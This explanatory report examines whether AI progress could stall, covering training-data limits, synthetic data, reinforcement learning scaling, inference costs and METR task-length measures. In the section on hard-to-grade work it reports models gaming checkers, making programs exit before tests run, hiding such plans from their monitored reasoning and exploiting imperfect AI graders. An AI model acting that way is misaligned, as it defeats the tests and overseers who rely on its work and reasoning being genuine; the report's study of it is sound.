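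Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset the size of Llama 3's, 15 trillion tokens, would grow to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The published projection, which also accounts for limits on compute, is that developers will use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They would reach that point about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Some leading developers don't disclose the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how close the frontier already is to using the full stock.

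Data from other sources could postpone the shortage. Private messages and closed social media platforms would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and they regard training on private messages as a grave violation of privacy. They put the world's images and videos at the equivalent of 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens and conclude that these wouldn't prevent a bottleneck either. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, suggests instead that images, video and audio might expand the stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. But this would help only if models learned as much of value from video as from text, and Epoch AI notes that they still perform worse with images than with language.

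The token count may also overstate the supply. A small model can learn something from each of two articles that describe the same event in different words. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), more capable models learn nearly the same thing from both, so the second article acts like an exact copy. If this effect continues in frontier models, the supply of useful data shrinks as models improve.

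### Getting more from the same text

One pass through a dataset is called an epoch, and developers can train for several. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how long this keeps working by training about 400 models for up to 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion fresh tokens once. They then fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

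D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Repeating training data helps less with each pass. According to a fitted formula, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16. The stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so adding this gain to it would count repetition twice.

Later work found that repeating data can give worse results than this formula implies. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many epochs raised the loss because the models started to memorise their training text. Making the model bigger didn't help much, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen similar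 failures and left most of them out of their fit.

Kim and colleagues also found remedies. They increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to over 30 times its usual strength. They trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Together, these reached the same loss with 5.17 times less data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit.

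At the historical rate of growth, a fivefold saving in data would equal nearly two years of dataset growth. It is unclear whether the saving would carry over to frontier models, because Llama 3's dataset is 75,000 times larger than the one in these experiments. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that ensembling keeps lowering the loss on fixed data. Its method cut perplexity by 14% compared with earlier recipes, but its experiments used even less text, 100 million tokens.

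Some of the scarcest training data is specialised. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) covered code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and found that the best number of repetitions hardly depends on how much unique text there is. Developers can therefore use a small model to look for the best number with little compute. Diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps, may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that, when data is limited, they outperform models that write one token after another.

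### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can also generate their own training text, and in 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. Researchers disagree about whether synthetic text can replace human writing.

The most famous warning about training on model-generated data is a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) describes their set-up, in which each model trains only on data produced by the previous one. If a model's output leaves out something rare, the next model never learns about it. Over the generations, the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. This is called model collapse, and it happens even when each model is just a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one.

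Developers don't have to work this way, since they can keep the human text they already own. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes between replacing old data and adding to it. Replacement removes all the human text after one generation. If data accumulates instead, the share of human text still falls towards zero, but collapse is no longer inevitable. *When Models Don't Collapse* partly supports this. It proves that accumulation can prevent collapse if the models are well behaved, but it also gives examples of models that collapse even when data accumulates.

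Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a synthetic share of 0.1% can stop a model from generalising better, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns about small shares. But experiments with language models are more encouraging. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on various mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained on one-third rephrased web pages, which another model had produced, and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone, at least with larger datasets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, though it did no harm. Mixtures containing textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch showed the patterns that collapse theory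 predicts. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

The kind of synthetic text therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount. A rephrased page keeps the facts and much of the variety of the original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further by rewarding a generator for staying faithful to a human source and for producing text that the new model learns from. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that larger models benefit more from synthetic data, but that better generators eventually stop adding to the benefit. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* found that synthetic datasets also gain variety slowly as they grow. On this evidence, synthetic text extends the supply of human text but doesn't replace it. Mathematics and programming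 may be exceptions because answers are easy to check.

### The claim that pretraining had hit a wall

In late 2024, several news organisations reported that making models larger was bringing smaller improvements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and wasn't consistently better at programming. Bloomberg, quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's own goals and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* mentions a similar report from Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X that "there is no wall", as Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*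 recounts.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet the gains from pretraining were roughly in line with past experience. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute had brought gains of 14% and 19% on these tests. But o1 had come out a few months before GPT-4.5, and reinforcement learning was a much cheaper way to improve at mathematics and code.

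GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each generation using about 100 times as much training compute as the last. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine. New methods made later training more cost-effective, so the same $2 million could bring a model pretrained for $20 million to the same level. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and spare compute to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

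In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Their progress through 2025 is therefore a poor test of whether much larger pretraining runs would have produced much better models.

The ECI record kept rising after 2024, but it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed. *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* (Tunguz, 2025) takes Google's Gemini 3 as confirmation that pretraining still improves models, but Tunguz writes as an investor and relies largely on one release. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Its Pro version scored 6.6 points above GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI, but that score combines the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and better methods. Comparing the perplexity of base models on the same test text would isolate the effect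 of pretraining.

### What an outright stall would require

Pretraining could stall if the scaling law broke down, though Epoch AI finds little public evidence of this. It could also stall if the law held but lower loss stopped bringing useful skills. That is harder to rule out, especially if developers switch to very different data. The more familiar worry is that developers will run out of data, but the scaling law implies that the effects of a shortage would be gradual.

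On current trends, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^29 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so with 20 tokens per parameter the best dataset size is √(20/6 × 10^29), or about 580 trillion tokens, roughly twice the effective stock of human text. Training on 300 trillion tokens instead would raise the loss by only about 0.002 with the corrected constants, or about 0.005 with the original ones. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to get a cheaper model, they would want about 1,300 trillion tokens, over four times the stock.

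Data would be a hard limit this decade only if new types of data, synthetic text and more efficient training all fell short at frontier scale. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. Villalobos and colleagues also thought that developers would probably find a way around the shortage.

For model training as a whole to stall, both pretraining and the later stages of training would have to stop producing gains. GPT-5 set a record on the ECI even though its training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's.

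## Reinforcement learning, inference compute and new architectures

Most of GPT-5's gains came from the later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning, and from the longer reasoning that this training made possible. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, these methods raised ECI scores by about 21 points without a new base model.

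### How a model learns from checkable answers

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which compares it with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

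If all 16 attempts fail, however, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify this as a blind spot, because a model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its reach. It also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

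Pretraining has no such gap, since the model learns something from every token of text, no matter how badly it predicted that token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pretraining does.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

The most thorough public study of how these gains grow with compute comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted this curve:

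R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after the developer has used compute C on reinforcement learning, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the largest run, B was about 1.7, which means that using twice C_mid brings 76% of the possible gain, four times brings 91%, and ten times brings 98%. The next tenfold increase can therefore add only 2% of the total. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems levels off much sooner than pretraining, which has much smaller exponents. In pretraining, ten times the parameters still leaves 45% of the loss due to limited model size, whereas ten times the compute near the top of the reinforcement learning curve leaves only 2% of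 the remaining gap.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments, most of them with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, they correctly predicted the model's performance after 100,000. Their fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of 64.5%, whereas a power law fitted to the same data implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

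The ceiling applies to one model and one set of training data, and developers can raise it. In one comparison, calculating the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it, though they slowed early progress. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Several other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

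Industry reports from 2026 show that there was room for further gains, but not how much. Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its MAI-Thinking-1 model for many thousands of steps with log-linear gains, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount. Meta reports a similar pattern for its Muse Spark model. But the middle of an S-curve also looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can reliably estimate the ceiling from a run that stops before the curve bends.

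### New abilities or better odds

The ceiling might depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

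The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers checked the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for 24.

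A hypothetical example shows how training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem X in 10% of attempts and problem Y in 1% before training, then solves X in 60% and Y in none afterwards. Its average success rate rises from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve X and would have a 92% chance of solving Y, while the trained model could solve only X.

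Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and that the base model limits what these methods can achieve. Even if they are right, the gain in reliability matters a lot. Few users can make hundreds of attempts and pick out the right one, and an agent that must get many steps right in a row needs each step to be reliable. But reliability can't rise above 100%, so on this view reinforcement learning would eventually depend on pretraining for anything new.

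Later studies found exceptions, which *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) attributes to changes in conditions, such as longer training, solutions from outside the model, or more interaction with an environment. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, trained the model briefly on a stronger model's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 across five small models by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and would need solutions from human experts or from a much slower search.

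*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer varies with the task, the training data and the base model. The most common pattern was the one Yue and colleagues reported, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used one that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the base model lacked a strategy. Cheng and colleagues also prove that making rare strategies more common can be enough to widen the range of problems a model solves.

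Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control everything a model has seen. Shen and colleagues pretrained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred, while on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, so a stall in pretraining would probably weaken reinforcement learning too. However, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose with the total budget.

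All these experiments used models much smaller than those at the frontier. They give good reason to think that reinforcement learning depends on the base model, but they don't show that any frontier model is close to its limit.

### The cost of further gains

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued that the compute used for reasoning training couldn't keep growing as fast as it had at first. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that apparently covers only the reasoning stage. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 operations, or roughly 170 times as many. If reasoning training grew tenfold every four months, it would reach that scale in about nine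 months. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute, and he found much the same slope in the training curve for o3.

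On that slope, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 15 points to the score. A tenfold increase every four months would add 45 points a year, and fourfold annual growth would add 9. The change Epoch AI predicted would cut annual progress on a test of this kind by four-fifths, which is a severe slowdown but not a plateau.

Ord's argument about cost is more worrying for developers. When reinforcement learning made up about 1% of training compute, increasing it tenfold raised the total by less than a tenth. Once it equals pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that matching the jump from one numbered GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from parity with pretraining, he wrote, that increase would require five years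 of the world's electricity production.

That would leave inference compute as the main way to turn money into better answers. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that recent progress had already come mostly from using more of it. The first reasoning models did much better than their predecessors largely because they could make good use of far longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one of his examples. But a developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model.

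Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slopes. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with basic GRPO, though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3 did.

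The cost of inference is also falling. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI estimates that inference costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones.

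If the cost fell fivefold a year and developers kept spending the same amount on inference, they could afford the equivalent of five times as much reasoning each year. On the o1 chart, a fivefold increase corresponds to a gain of about 21 points. So inference compute could keep improving results for a while without bigger budgets, if costs kept falling and longer reasoning still helped.

The ECI frontier was still rising on trend in September 2026. This is evidence against an early halt in progress from reasoning training, but it doesn't refute Ord's argument, because he expected another jump or two after GPT-5, from a further 10- or 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning, before the easy gains ended. Some of the improvement may also have come from pretraining, where SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its problems. Results from 2027 and 2028 will test Ord's argument better.

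### Work that is hard to grade

Outside mathematics and code, reinforcement learning runs into what *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability", because many subjects have no clear right answer. It might take years to find out whether a legal strategy worked, and two good editors may disagree about the same essay.

The evidence is mixed on whether skills learned from mathematics carry over to such work. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to the Qwen model's training helped with code but not with everything else.

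In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect for a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models still fitted newer ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. Better training after pretraining could explain this pattern if it helped mathematics much more than most other subjects. The pattern also fits CFG's version of a plateau, in which specialised skills keep improving but general ability doesn't.

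Even when a program can check the work, a model may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. If the task is to fix faulty code and the checker runs ten tests, the model could write code that recognises those ten inputs and prints the expected results. It would get full marks, and training would make the trick more common. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned to make programs exit before the tests ran. When they penalised the model for mentioning such plans in its reasoning, it learned to hide them and kept cheating.

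Where no program can check answers, developers can use another AI model as the grader, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against an imperfect grader and used a second grader as the true standard. The imperfect grader's scores kept rising, but the second grader's scores rose and then fell, so more compute past the peak made the models worse. Exploiting the grader can therefore set a ceiling well below the one in the S-curve, and a developer who watched only the training scores wouldn't notice.

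Better graders would raise this ceiling. Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than writing a good one, so a stronger model may be able to supervise work that its predecessor couldn't judge. Developers can also pay experts to write detailed marking criteria. Both are expensive, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that enough suitable problems might be hard to find or generate.

### The case for a new architecture

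Some researchers think refining current models can't solve these difficulties. One of the main gaps they point to is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, and software can save notes for the next one, but the model itself doesn't get better at the job as a new employee would.

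Continuing to train a model can damage abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Gemma model on another model's worked solutions in mathematics, it got worse at every kind of non-mathematical task they tested. Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, but less. A company that wanted its assistant to learn every day would have to keep these losses from adding up.

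The lack of continual learning limits what AI can do, but it wouldn't necessarily stop progress. Developers already release new models several times a year, and each can include lessons from the last. Longer working memory and better notes may also be good enough for many jobs. Continual learning would matter more if other methods stopped producing gains, because the work models do would become a new source of training data.

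Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues more broadly that predicting words can't give a system an adequate understanding of the physical world, lasting memory or the ability to plan. In 2022 he proposed systems that learn to predict an abstract description of what will happen next, for instance that a glass will fall and break, without predicting every detail of the scene. Such a system could compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one.

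LeCun has also argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to make fatal errors in long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing such an error, an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that models can't recover from mistakes, but reasoning models often notice an error and try again. On the o1 chart, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 20% to 80%, whereas the calculation implies that accuracy should fall. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, because success in mathematics is little evidence of success there.

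In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

The AAAI survey asked whether current approaches would reach general intelligence, not whether they would keep improving, so the result isn't a forecast of a plateau, though people sometimes cite it as one. Someone could expect large gains every year until 2030 and still think that general intelligence requires a new idea. Many respondents may also expect researchers to find that idea. The survey is better evidence against a smooth path to human-level AI than for several years of marginal improvement.

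### How fast methods improve

Smaller improvements in method add up, so progress can continue without a completely new architecture. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues analysed results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so efficiency could have grown between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

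Reasoning training then added an improvement that their data couldn't include. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1 as a major algorithmic advance because it did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science without much more training compute. Meta says it can now match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick, from about a year before, with less than a tenth of the compute. This would be an unusually fast gain, but it is a company's claim about its own work, and Llama 4 was a disappointing baseline.

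These rates might not hold if compute stopped growing. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which earlier work had put at a factor of about 22,000. They tested the main innovations on small models and added others from published studies, but could explain a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of compute, so it hardly shows up in small experiments.

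Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in a small training run and a tenth as much in a large one. As developers move from small runs to large ones, measured efficiency rises fivefold without any new invention. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the improvement would stop too. It is therefore probably too optimistic to assume that efficiency would keep nearly tripling each year on a fixed supply of compute.

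### What would leave developers without a successor

For model training to stall, developers would have to run out of ways to raise the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, including better training recipes, new problems and stronger base models. Longer reasoning would have to stop helping, or become too expensive despite falling costs. Attempts to grade open-ended work would have to fail or produce models that mainly fooled their graders. And no new method could arrive in time to replace these.

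The last condition is the easiest to meet. If the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024 were the two most recent changes of that size, such changes come about once every seven years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance that none will appear in a given three-year period is about 65%. Two events are far too few for a reliable estimate, and many more people and much more money now go into the search, but a new architecture still can't be counted on to arrive by a particular date.

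The other conditions are harder to meet together because the methods have partly different limits. A shortage of good problems would hold back reinforcement learning but wouldn't make inference more expensive, and better graders would help even if pretraining had stopped. Compute is the main limit they share. Larger base models, longer training and many of the experiments behind better methods need it, so a shortage could hold back several of them at once.

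## Agents and long tasks

Progress on agents could stall even if the models behind them kept improving, because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail. One uncorrected mistake early on, such as editing the wrong copy of a file, can spoil hours of later work. Whether an agent can finish a long task therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many it corrects, as well as on how hard a problem the model can solve.

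### How small errors add up

LeCun's calculation about long answers also applies to the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. That chance falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

| Steps done correctly | Length at a 50% chance of success | Length at an 80% chance of success |
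|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models carry out a plan they already have, and shows that ever smaller gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. Scores on short questions can therefore flatten while agents are still improving quickly.

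In this simple picture, an agent's range stops growing only when its error rate stops falling. Some errors may have causes that better training doesn't remove, such as instructions that leave out something the agent needs to know. Suppose errors of skill start at 1% of steps and halve every year, while missing information causes errors in a further 0.1%. The agent's range at even odds is 63 steps at first, then 115, 198 and 308 steps over the next three years. This initially looks much like exponential growth, but the range can never pass 693 steps, even if errors of skill disappear.

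Real agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten can complete tasks as long as one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in task length mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting a file that nobody backed up. But agents would plateau only if the rate of uncorrected errors stopped falling, and developers can lower that rate by preventing errors or by catching them.

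### How METR measures task length

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, because steps are hard to count consistently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method behind METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

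AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, about eight times in the original version according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each agent METR fits this curve:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs to do the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall each time t doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%. A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works or how long anyone could safely leave it alone.

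| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table METR (2026) published in January with the new suite. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

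In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that this lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, at 14.5 hours. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks. The earlier switch to the new suite had changed some values more, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Individual horizons are therefore rough estimates, and comparing them across versions adds further uncertainty.

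### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that METR's curves have their shape because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as in the table of steps above.

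Later results don't fit Ord's model, which assumes that an agent fails at a constant rate. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent failed more often on short tasks than the model predicts, and less often on very long ones. In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

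*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Yet its overall 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, roughly a sixth as long. This is because the agent fails at many short tasks of the harder kind, while nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

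Repeated runs can help separate these possibilities. If the failure rate doesn't rise during a task, the chance that two runs both succeed can't exceed the chance of a single success on tasks twice as long. For the five frontier models in METR's original release, Zhao found that pairs of runs succeeded together more often than this limit allows, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao warns that the pattern could arise just because human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

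CFG's plateau scenario assumes that agents lose track of long tasks. Rising failure rates could mean that they do, but the current evidence is too weak to show it.

Most failures aren't random slips. Nguyen and Fithian report that in 83% of cases, an agent either solved a task in all its runs or failed in all of them. If runs were independent, METR's standard type of curve would predict about 60%. So although the formula p^n is a good guide to how improvements compound, it describes poorly why a particular agent fails. Running the same agent again will rarely turn a failure into a success, even with a perfect checker to pick out the successful runs. Better tools may help, but many of these tasks probably need a more capable model, so a stall in model training would fairly quickly stall progress in agents too.

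### A trend that has outgrown its tests

Most tasks in METR's original suite took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. METR also described its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. As with other saturated benchmarks, a chart that stopped at the limit of what the tasks can measure could look like a plateau.

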